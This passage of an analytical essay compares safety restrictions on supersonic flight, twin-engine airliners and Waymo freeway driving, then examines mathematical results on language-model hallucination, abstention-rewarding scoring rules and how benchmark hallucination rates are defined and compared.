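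The FAA aims to adopt a final rule by mid-2027, and the ban applies until then. Dan Rutherford of the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, objects that a UN expert group abandoned this pressure measure in 2014 because it does not reflect how annoying a boom is. The ear responds to how suddenly the pressure rises as well as to its peak, so a limit on the peak alone could reject a quiet aircraft like the X-59 and accept a more annoying one. The House of Representatives has passed a stricter bill that would allow no boom to reach the ground, but the Senate had not voted on it by July 2026.

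The ban clearly didn't stop research on quieter aircraft. The rule allowed test flights, NASA paid for much of the work, and both the 2003 demonstration and Boom's flights took place while the ban was in force. The ban probably had a larger effect on commercial development. A manufacturer that spent billions on a quieter airliner would have gained no right to fly it over land, and for most of this period the FAA had not published a noise level to aim for.

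Supersonic airliners faced obstacles besides noise. Congress stopped funding an American one in 1971, before the ban. Concorde could legally fly supersonic over the ocean, but it burned so much fuel that few airlines wanted it. Many other countries also banned overland booms, so there is no large market without a ban for comparison. The ban never applied over water, which makes up most of the New York to London route that supporters of the repeal advertise at about three hours. The ban did rule out a faster trip from New York to Los Angeles, but perhaps no airline could have offered one at a price people would pay.

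A noise limit in 1973 would have protected people on the ground just as well as the speed limit did. It would also have given manufacturers a target, much as the 1970 emission limits did for cars.

### A limit that widens with reliability: twin-engine airliners

In 1953 American regulators required airliners with two or three engines to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, at the speed the aircraft could fly with one engine out. Piston engines failed often, and an aircraft that lost one over the ocean needed to land before it lost another. The regulators later exempted three-engine aircraft. By the 1980s jet engines were far more reliable, but the limit still forced twin-engine aircraft to take longer routes across the Atlantic or avoid crossing it.

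The FAA relaxed the limit in stages. From 1985 it allowed approved airlines to fly twin-engine planes up to 120 minutes from an airport, under a system called *extended twin-engine operations*, or ETOPS. In 1988 it added a 180-minute level, and since 2007 manufacturers and airlines have been able to qualify for longer limits. The Boeing 777 received approval for 330 minutes in 2011.

Each extension depends on how often crews have to shut down an engine in flight, averaged over all aircraft worldwide with the same airframe and engine. The limit is 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for 120 minutes, 0.02 for 180 minutes and 0.01 for anything longer.

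A rough calculation shows why these numbers make sense. If r is the shutdown rate per engine hour, T the length of the flight and D the time to the nearest airport, then

chance of losing both engines ≈ (2 × r × T) × (r × D)

The first bracket is the chance that either engine fails during the flight, and the second is the chance that the other fails before landing. For an eight-hour flight that is always at the maximum distance from an airport, the results are:

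| Distance from an airport | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Chance of losing both engines |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 12.5 million flights |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 52 million flights |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 114 million flights |

Halving the engine shutdown rate cuts the calculated risk to a quarter, because the rate enters the formula twice, while doubling the distance only doubles the risk. The calculated risk therefore falls even though the aircraft flies farther from a place to land.

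The formula assumes that the two engines fail independently, and sometimes they don't. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 on an approved extended flight lost both engines over the Atlantic because of a fuel leak. The pilots glided to the Azores and everyone survived. The rules are meant to limit such shared causes, for instance by restricting when the same mechanic can do the same job on both engines. They also cover matters unrelated to the engines, such as how long the aircraft can suppress a fire in the cargo hold.

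The burden of proof is on the companies, which at first had to show a record in service. An airline normally needed a year of flying with 120-minute approval before it could apply for 180, so each level produced the evidence for the next. Later the FAA also accepted intensive testing, and the 777 entered service in 1995 with 180-minute approval. Permission also depends on continued performance. If an airline's engine shutdown rate over 12 months exceeds a set level, it has to investigate the causes and report to the FAA.

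Engine makers had good reason to improve under this system, because a lower shutdown rate opened new routes to their customers. Twins later replaced most three- and four-engine airliners on ocean routes, mainly because they are cheaper to run. Manufacturers would have wanted reliable engines anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the rule. But unlike the supersonic ban, the rule didn't stop airlines from using the improvement.

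### A limit imposed after failures: Waymo on California freeways

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis without human drivers in several American cities. In 2025 it began taking passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases in April and May 2026 in which Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. Six cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking a ramp as closed. On May 18, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane, because the software failed to recognise the zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

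Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips, changed the software to recognise construction zones better and slow down near them, and resumed the trips on June 25. But between October 1 and November 6, Waymo cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and the next day one tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo updated its software again on November 6. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

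On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard". The restriction is fairly narrow, since the cars can still use ordinary streets and Waymo can test on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel. Waymo also suspended driverless freeway trips in other states, where California's order does not apply. It then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over the problem with closed lanes. Rivers reports that the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways, because Waymo has no final fix.

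The freeway ban is to stay in place until Waymo "demonstrates" effective corrective action, as quoted in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, adds that the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Neither account gives a failure rate that would count as reliable, or a date for a decision.

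Waymo's crash record is very good. Over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had, and 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury. This implies about three serious-injury crashes instead of about 58. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but independent research supports it. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. In that study, Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was relatively small.

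These figures don't show whether the cars are safe on freeways. Waymo's comparison covers only ordinary streets because the company did not yet have enough freeway miles for a statistical comparison. A car that is safer on average, avoiding hundreds of ordinary crashes, may also still be unusually dangerous to road crews in closed lanes, who don't benefit from the ride.

Waymo says that none of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury. That is only slightly reassuring. Even if the incidents were independent, we could only conclude with 95 percent confidence that the chance of an injury is below about 24 percent per incident. They probably weren't independent, since cars with the same software made the same mistake in groups.

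The DMV's decision looks reasonable because Waymo had two chances to fix the problem and the mistake recurred after each. But if passengers switch to human-driven cars for freeway trips, and Waymo's safety advantage on ordinary streets carries over to freeways, the restriction will lead to some crashes that Waymo would have avoided. Nobody has published the mileage needed to estimate how many.

### What makes a restriction easier to end

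| Restriction | Safety | Lost benefit | Reason to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney Clause | Keeps out new carcinogenic additives, but not similar natural chemicals | Useful additives with a negligible risk | Strong for finding a substitute, weak for reducing a trace |
| Supersonic ban | Prevented nearly all civil booms over land | Faster overland flights, if airlines could have made them pay | Weak, because a quieter aircraft gained little |
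| Twin-engine limit | Calculated risk falls as the limit widens | Longer routes until engines qualified | Strong, with a published target |
| Waymo freeway bar | Protects road workers, with an unknown effect on other crashes | Driverless freeway trips | Strong, but with a vague target |

The twin-engine limit is the best of these restrictions, but regulators can't copy it everywhere. Engine shutdowns are easy to count and usually harmless, because the other engine keeps working. Regulators could therefore measure the danger from thousands of minor failures without waiting for aircraft to crash. The Delaney Clause covers cancer, which may appear decades later and can't be traced to a particular additive, so regulators can't collect a comparable record.

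Waymo's case is closer to the engines. A car that enters an empty closed lane does no harm, and the company can count how often this happens. The DMV could, for example, require evidence that a car makes this mistake less than once in 10,000 closures. By the same arithmetic as for the heater, that would take about 30,000 closures without a mistake, and Waymo could collect them with specialists ready to take over. But Waymo changes its software far more often than an airline changes its engines. Waymo might never finish if every update reset the count to zero, but if none did, the evidence could come from a version that is no longer on the road.

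## Can language model errors be eliminated? The mathematical arguments

Barring driverless cars from freeways makes sense as a temporary measure because better software might make the ban unnecessary. Some researchers argue that language models will always require caution, however much the software improves. Since 2023 several groups have published mathematical proofs about hallucination, and journalists reported one of them as proof that the problem can't be fixed. The theorems don't contradict each other, but they define a model, a question and an error differently, so a regulator who ignores the definitions could draw conflicting conclusions from them.

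### A question that defeats every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, asked whether anyone could ever eliminate hallucination completely. Testing can't answer that, because nobody can try every possible question. They therefore replaced the real world with a much simpler mathematical one:

- A question is any string of characters, and it has exactly one correct answer.
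- A language model is any computer program that takes a question and always finishes with some output.
- The model learns only from examples of questions with their correct answers, though it can have as many examples as its developers like.
- The model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, there is at least one question that it gets wrong.

The proof uses the diagonal argument, which the mathematician Georg Cantor used in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Put all the models in one numbered list and all the questions in another, and write down every model's answer to every question. Here is a small version in which the answers are numbers:

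| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model B | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model C | 5 | 7 | **1** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Each correct answer in the bottom row is the bold number in its column plus one, so model A is wrong on question 1, model B on question 2 and model C on question 3. The same method works for any infinite list of models that a computer could generate, which covers all current models at every stage of their training. A stronger version makes each correct answer differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. Model number 50 is then wrong on question 50 and every question after it, so every model on the list makes infinitely many mistakes.

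The proof's weakness is that it defines the correct answers by contradicting the models' answers, whereas Paris is the capital of France whatever the models output. Even in this artificial world, a program that calculates the bottom row gets everything right, but it isn't on the list. No single training method can find the right program *whatever the truth turns out to be*. Developers don't need such a method, because they only have to deal with one world.

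Xu and colleagues extend the result to real models by arguing that their formal world is part of the real one. This argument is weak for everyday questions. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities. Getting a birthday wrong and inventing a court case are hallucinations of this kind.

The argument is stronger for tasks that are too hard for a computer. A model can't feasibly list every 50-letter string of a's and b's, because there are about 1.1 quadrillion of them. No program can work out in every case whether one statement of first-order logic, a standard formal language, follows from another. But a model can decline such tasks, and its user loses little.

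The theorem has two further limits that matter to a regulator. It doesn't cover a model that gets information from sources other than training examples, such as a search engine, a calculator or a database, as popular chatbots now do. It also doesn't cover a model that never answers. Xu and colleagues point out that a model may decline any number of questions, but once it answers one from outside its training data, there is some possible world in which that answer is wrong.

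"Hallucination is Inevitable" concludes that models should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without outside aids or human control, and it calls for regulation to stop people using models beyond their abilities. These restrictions may be good policy, but the paper's theorem gives them little support. It provides no error rate, doesn't separate dangerous everyday uses from harmless ones, and applies just as well to a spam filter that learns from examples.

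### Infinitely many errors at a rate near zero

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept this theorem and prove a slightly stronger version. They object that the theorem counts the questions a model gets wrong without weighting them by how often people ask them.

Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers the first 20 questions correctly and every later one incorrectly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but users ask one of those later questions only about once in a million times.

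Suzuki and colleagues prove that something similar holds in general. Whatever the correct answers are, and whichever questions people tend to ask, there is a training method that brings the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as anyone wants, given enough good data. Their proof describes a very crude method, which they call a rote memoriser:

1. Choose a length such that users rarely ask longer questions.
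2. Collect so many training examples that they almost certainly include nearly all the shorter questions that users ask with any frequency.
3. Store each question with its answer.
4. If a user asks a stored question, return the stored answer. Otherwise return nothing.

Even if every blank answer counts as an error, the errors occur only on long questions and on very unusual short ones. With more data, the developer can make both groups as rare as necessary.

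Building this would be impractical, because with 26 letters and a space there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of up to 20 characters, and each extra character multiplies that number by 27. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid this growth unless it assumes something about the questions and answers. They think real models need far less data, because real language has a great deal of structure that a model can exploit. But a regulator can't use the proof to work out how much data a real model needs to reach a given error rate.

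The other assumptions are also generous. They are that all the training answers are acceptable, that users ask the same mix of questions that the training data contained, and that the correct answers never change.

A company stuck at one error in 100 answers therefore can't use Xu's theorem to explain why it can't reach one in 10,000, and a regulator can't use Suzuki's theorem as evidence that the company could get there by next year.

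A model with a low average error rate can also be dangerous on a particular kind of question, just as Waymo's cars could have a good crash record overall and still endanger road crews. If one question in a million is about a rare and deadly drug interaction, a model can get every one of those wrong and still have an excellent error rate.

### Facts that appear only once

Neither theorem explains why a chatbot makes up a birthday, but knowing how developers train a model helps. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the program learns to predict the text in a huge collection of documents, which produces a *base model*. In *post-training*, developers adjust the base model to make it more useful and to reduce false statements, among other things. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a minimum error rate for base models.

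Their result depends on *calibration*, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. A base model is well calibrated if the statements it gives a certain probability appear about that often in ordinary text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because a badly calibrated model predicts text less well.

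Now suppose the training text mentions birthdays ten times. Four of the mentions are of Albert Einstein's, four are of Marie Curie's, and two come from obituaries of private individuals who appear nowhere else. One-off facts are then 20 percent of the mentions. A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share to estimate how often the *next* mention will be of somebody new. The idea is that a collection with many one-offs has probably missed many similar facts. (Ten mentions are far too few for a good estimate, but a real training set has plenty.)

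So about 20 percent of future birthday statements will concern people the model has no data on, and a birthday can't be worked out from a name. A calibrated base model will still write such statements about as often as they appear in real text. It has to guess the date, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

Kalai and colleagues extended this in their 2025 paper to models that answer questions, and to training text in which some of the answers are "I don't know". With at least 99 percent probability,

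error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples that are one-off facts, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. People usually summarise the result by saying that if 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the base model will get at least 20 percent wrong, which is a fair approximation for a very large training set. When s is 20 percent and calibration is perfect, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 18.9 percent with a billion examples, but only 7.7 percent with a million. The paper also proves that a calibrated model doesn't have to do much worse than s, so with enough data s is close to the lowest error rate such a model can achieve.

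The theorem sets no minimum error rate for facts that appear many times in the training text, such as the capitals of countries. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or in the titles of publications, which usually appear in several places. Yet invented references have been among the most notorious hallucinations, probably because a neural network stores a list of titles less reliably than a database built from the same training text would.

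By the same reasoning, invented court decisions should be among the easier hallucinations to prevent. A published decision normally appears in more than one place, and ordinary software can check whether it exists. It is harder to check whether a model has described a real decision correctly.

### Why writing is harder than checking

One-off facts are a special case of a more general result in the 2025 paper. Imagine a test made up of single statements. Half of them are true statements from the training text, and the other half are falsehoods picked at random from all the plausible ones. The task is to sort the true from the false. Any base model can take this test if the examiner counts a statement as "accepted" whenever the model would produce it with a probability above 1/E, where E is now the number of plausible falsehoods. The theorem is that

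error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ

where V is the number of true statements and δ again measures poor calibration. For most kinds of fact there are far more plausible falsehoods than truths, so V/E is small. The model then makes errors in its own writing at least about twice as often as it makes them on the test.

The factor of two comes from looking at the two ways to fail the test:

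- **The model accepts a falsehood.** The E falsehoods share half of the test, so each makes up 1/(2E) of it. But the model accepted this one because it would write it with a probability above 1/E, which is at least twice as much.
- **The model rejects a truth.** Suppose the truths that it rejects make up 10 percent of the training text, and so 5 percent of the test. A calibrated model also spends 10 percent of its own output on statements to which it gives such low probabilities. Hardly any of that output can be true, because there are only V true statements and each has a probability of at most 1/E. Almost the whole 10 percent is therefore false, which is twice the 5 percent.

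In the birthday example, the formula's lower bound is almost equal to the actual error rate. A model with no information about someone's birthday gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364. It therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and fails half of the test. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 50 percent − 1/364, or 99.73 percent. The actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.73 percent.

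Statisticians have studied for decades why programs misclassify things, and this theorem lets them apply that work to hallucination. When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a model can't infer the ones missing from its data. Other errors come from poor model design. Language models of the 1980s typically predicted each word from the previous two. These models can't tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" came too early in the sentence. Given one sentence of each kind, they must be wrong at least half the time. No model of that design could avoid this error, but it disappeared once models could read the whole sentence.

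In a more recent example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. Models like this one process text in chunks of several letters, which makes single letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step, spelled the word out and found the one D. Someone who had tested only V3 might have concluded that language models can't count letters.

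### Did OpenAI prove that the problem is permanent?

The 2025 paper made news because three of the four people who wrote it worked at OpenAI. Gyana Swain's article in the trade magazine Computerworld was headlined "OpenAI Admits AI Hallucinations Are Mathematically Inevitable, Not Just Engineering Flaws". Mind Matters' *AI Will Keep Hallucinating, says OpenAI* (2025) repeated Computerworld's account that better engineering cannot overcome "fundamental mathematical constraints". IIT Library's guide for university students, *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, cites both the Computerworld article and the paper, and describes hallucinations as inevitable even if they become less frequent. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* was a little closer to the paper, since it added that models may get better at recognising their own uncertainty.

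But the paper contains a passage headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". Its counterexample is a program that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to anything they don't cover. The program can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates. The theorem therefore implies that it is badly calibrated, and it is, because it writes "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in ordinary text.

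Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) go further in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*. They write that a model should not hallucinate after post-training and so should be poorly calibrated. Calibration here means making specific claims as often as the training text does, a tendency the model has to give up. It still needs calibration in another sense, a reliable estimate of its own chance of being right, to decide when to abstain.

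The journalists had some basis for their reports, since OpenAI accepts that some questions are unanswerable. Whether the problem is permanent therefore depends on whether "I don't know" counts as a failure. It does under Xu's formal definition, which treats any output other than the one correct answer as a hallucination, but not under OpenAI's.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in presenting hallucination as avoidable, but anyone can check the counterexample without trusting the company. The counterexample proves little, though, because a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would serve just as well, and it would be useless. In practice, it matters how many questions a model can answer while rarely being wrong.

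### A scoring rule that rewards abstention

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess when they could abstain mainly because of the tests developers use to compare them. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday is then worth 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining is worth zero. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Developers choose between models partly by these scores, so they end up choosing models that guess.

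The proposed remedy is to add an instruction to each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so a model that wants the highest score should follow the instruction.

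| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

A model that is 80 percent sure should thus answer when the threshold is 0.5 or 0.75 and abstain when it is 0.9. (The 2025 paper gives the cost at 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. The 2026 version has the correct figure of 3.)

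A regulator can use the same formula to express how bad an error is. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold should be 0.9. Kalai and colleagues mention that a false claim about how much weight a lift can carry is worse than a made-up meaning for an acronym. They don't try to find the true harm of every error, because it depends on who is asking and why, so they settle for a penalty stated in the question. A regulator dealing with a single use, such as advice on drug doses, might be able to set a more realistic penalty.

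The 2026 paper also reports an experiment with four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions, such as when the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. The experiment tested a simple safety measure in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the measure lowered every model's score, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro falling from 0.71 to 0.61. When each question stated a one-point penalty for an error, the measure raised every score, and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.46 to 0.55. A developer who wants a high score would therefore adopt the measure only if errors were penalized.

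Without the safety measure, all four models scored below zero when the stated penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would still have scored higher. Telling a model to be careful is evidently not enough, and developers would probably have to train models under the new rule as well.

Search supplies facts that a model lacks, but when the search finds nothing useful, the usual scoring still rewards the model for guessing.

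### Would people use a model that abstains?

Wei Xing, a machine-learning researcher, objects that users would reject a chatbot that often declined to answer. If that is right, hallucination is irreducible in the sense that a remedy exists but companies can't use it without losing too many users.

In OpenAI's announcement of their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues published figures that show what users might give up in exchange for fewer wrong answers. On the same set of factual questions, the older model o4-mini was correct on 24 percent, wrong on 75 percent, and abstained on 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was correct on 22 percent, wrong on 26 percent, and abstained on 52 percent. For every 100 questions, the newer model gave two fewer correct answers and 49 fewer wrong ones. That looks like an excellent trade, but someone who never checks the answers would find the older model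 more helpful, because it rarely says "I don't know."

A company may therefore fear that cautious models will drive its customers to a more confident rival. The judges in the 1973 car emissions case had a similar worry about Ford and GM. A rule that binds every company removes much of this problem, so Xing's objection is stronger against voluntary abstention than against a legal standard. Some of the problem remains, because users could switch to a model from a country without the rule.

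People's tolerance for abstentions must also depend on the task. A lawyer who could be fined for citing an invented case has good reason to prefer an abstention, unlike someone who wants ideas for a birthday party.

### How much can a nearly error-free model answer?

Suppose users ask a model 1,000 questions. It has a 99.9 percent chance of being right on 500 of them, a 90 percent chance on 300 and a 40 percent chance on the remaining 200, and it can tell which are which. The figures are invented, but the pattern is general:

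| Rule | Questions answered | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 150.5 |
| Answer if more than 50% sure | 800 | 30.5 |
| Answer if more than 95% sure | 500 | 0.5 |
| Answer only if certain | 0 | 0 |

If the model declines the 200 hardest questions, it avoids 120 errors and the user loses only 80 correct answers. Moving to the last rule avoids half an error on average, and the user loses 500 answers. A legal requirement of zero errors would therefore effectively ban this model, while a strict limit above zero would preserve half of the service.

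The 2025 paper summarises work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas showing that a loss of this kind is unavoidable in principle. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. These "languages" are abstract sets of strings, so the work doesn't predict what percentage of questions a real chatbot would have to decline.

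Limited memory is another reason for errors. Kalai and Vempala note that even a model with a huge number of adjustable values has to use them for many kinds of information. To avoid inventing birthdays, a model must distinguish the names whose birthdays it has stored from all other names. According to a standard result in computer science, a program that always recognises its stored names, and mistakes an unknown name for a stored one with probability ε, needs at least about log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per stored name. That is about 10 bits for one mistake per thousand unknown names and 20 bits for one per million. To make no mistakes, the program would have to record the names exactly.

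A neural network doesn't organise its memory this neatly, so it probably needs more memory than the formula predicts. Still, the formula shows how an error that is impossible to eliminate within a fixed memory can be made a thousand times rarer by doubling that memory. A model that can consult an outside database also needs to store much less itself.

Changes in the world are harder to deal with. The argument about an unlimited future in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* is a particular problem for the abstention remedy, because a model also learns from the past how confident to be. A model that has always been right about who leads a country may remain confident after an election held after its training ended. Smaller differences from the training data can also cause errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or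 a pound of lead is heavier.

A model can look up the election result with a search engine, but search can't prepare it for every new kind of question. Encyclopaedias and human experts also go out of date, so this argument gives no special reason to restrict language models. It is a better reason to keep testing them after approval, because a model that passed last year may do worse on this year's questions even if nobody has changed it.

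### Which kind of "irreducible"?

| Result | Sense of "irreducible" that it supports | Why it doesn't settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, diagonal argument | Never zero, for a model that learns only from examples and has to cope with any possible truth | Says nothing about how often errors occur, and excludes models with outside tools |
| Suzuki and colleagues, rote memoriser | Never zero, but as rare as anyone wants in principle | The amount of data may be impossible to collect |
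| Kalai and Vempala, one-off facts | Not with pretraining alone | Developers can add post-training, abstention and databases |
| Kalai and colleagues, factor of two | Not with pretraining alone, for any kind of error that a base model can't recognise | A better design may recognise the error |
| Open-world argument | Never zero, for anyone who relies on past data | Applies to human experts as well |
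| Limits on coverage and memory | Zero errors not at an acceptable cost | A low error rate may be affordable |

Before treating hallucination as permanent, a regulator would want proof that no known method can bring a finished product's error rate down to a tolerable level. None of these theorems comes close to proving this. They also don't show that a company can reach a given error rate by a given date, which a regulator would want to know before setting a technology-forcing standard.

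The mathematics is more useful for deciding what such a standard should measure. A company could easily meet a limit on wrong answers alone by making its model decline nearly every question. A requirement to answer a certain share of questions correctly would encourage guessing, as the current tests do. A regulator would need to set both a maximum share of wrong answers and a minimum share of questions answered. It would also need to choose the questions carefully, since any model can do well on both measures if the questions are easy enough.

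## What measured error rates show

The closest existing test to this two-part measure is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. In autumn 2026 the company's "hallucination rates" for leading models ranged from 4 to 59 percent, but these rates are not the share of answers that a model gets wrong.

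### A rate that leaves out the correct answers

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. It shows how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't have the right answer, so it can rise even as the model improves. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 40. Its rate is 10/50, or 20 percent. The next version learns the answers to 30 of the questions that the old one declined, so it gets 80 right and 10 wrong and declines 10. Its rate is 10/20, or 50 percent, although it makes as many mistakes as before.

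To find the number of wrong answers per 100 questions, multiply the rate by the number of questions not answered correctly:

wrong answers per 100 = rate × (100 − correct answers per 100)

The table does this for five models. The effort setting controls how much computing a model spends on reasoning before it answers.

| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate | Correct per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Declined or partly answered |
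|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% | 65 to 79 | 12 to 21 | 9 to 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | about 57% | 79 | 12 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | about 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 |

The rates for Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The company gave Opus 5.5 a net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) of 48, which at a rate of 50 percent means about 65 right and 17 wrong per 100 questions. Similar arithmetic gives the rate for Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives no accuracy figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, only its rank, second to Fable 5.2, so the table shows a range for that model.

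Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives about five fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. A regulator who ranked the two by their published hallucination rates would favor the model that gives more wrong answers.

### Why other figures look so different

One set of results can also produce several percentages. Opus 5.5 was wrong on 17 percent of the questions, on about 21 percent of those it tried to answer, and on 50 percent of those it either got wrong or didn't answer. All three are reasonable measures, and a news report could call any of them the hallucination rate.

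Error rates depend even more on the task. The software company Vectara measures how often a model adds unsupported claims when it summarises a document. The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* reports that one Google model had a rate of 0.7 percent on that test in October 2025. Copying facts from a page is much easier than remembering them. By contrast, the European Broadcasting Union found that AI assistants misrepresented the news in 45 percent of test cases, according to the blog mr-branding (2025). That figure includes poor sourcing as well as false statements.

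AA-Omniscience questions are also harder than most of what people ask a chatbot. When the company updated the test in October 2026, it removed "saturated" questions, which had become so easy that they no longer separated good models from bad ones. The rate of 17 wrong answers per 100 therefore doesn't show how often Opus 5.5 gets easy questions wrong, such as what the capital of France is.

In September, before that update, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a 15 percent rate for Argon at high effort. On the new version of the test, Argon's rate was 4 percent, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed, from 51 to 50 percent. The update also corrected ambiguous and mistaken questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Because Argon seldom guesses, bad questions may have accounted for many of its apparent errors, though Google could also have altered the model in the meantime. Either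 way, Argon would have exceeded a legal limit of 10 percent in September and met it in October.

### How far the rate is a design choice

Leading models differ much less in how many questions they can answer correctly than in how they respond to the rest. Opus 5.5 gives about a third more correct answers than Argon, but more than eight times as many wrong ones. This suggests that much of the gap in wrong answers comes from which behaviour developers prefer and how they train their models.

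Comparisons within one company are better evidence, because the models have more in common. Carbon's rate is 11 percent at high effort but 4 percent at medium effort, so even a setting the customer chooses can more than halve it. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that when OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra in September, the rate fell from 92 to 51 percent while accuracy rose by four percentage points.

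It is only partly a choice, though, because a developer can't simply switch on a model's ability to tell which questions to decline. A low rate is easy to get without that ability. In an earlier set of Artificial Analysis results, the lowest rate, 1 percent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that can't know many of the answers and presumably declines nearly every question. Argon's result is more impressive because it still gets almost half of a hard test right.

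Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Artificial Analysis deducts only one point for each wrong answer. The next table shows the scores recalculated with the heavier penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed for more dangerous errors.

| Model and effort setting | Wrong answer costs 1 | Costs 3 | Costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 67 | 43 | −29 |
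| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 46 | 42 | 29 |

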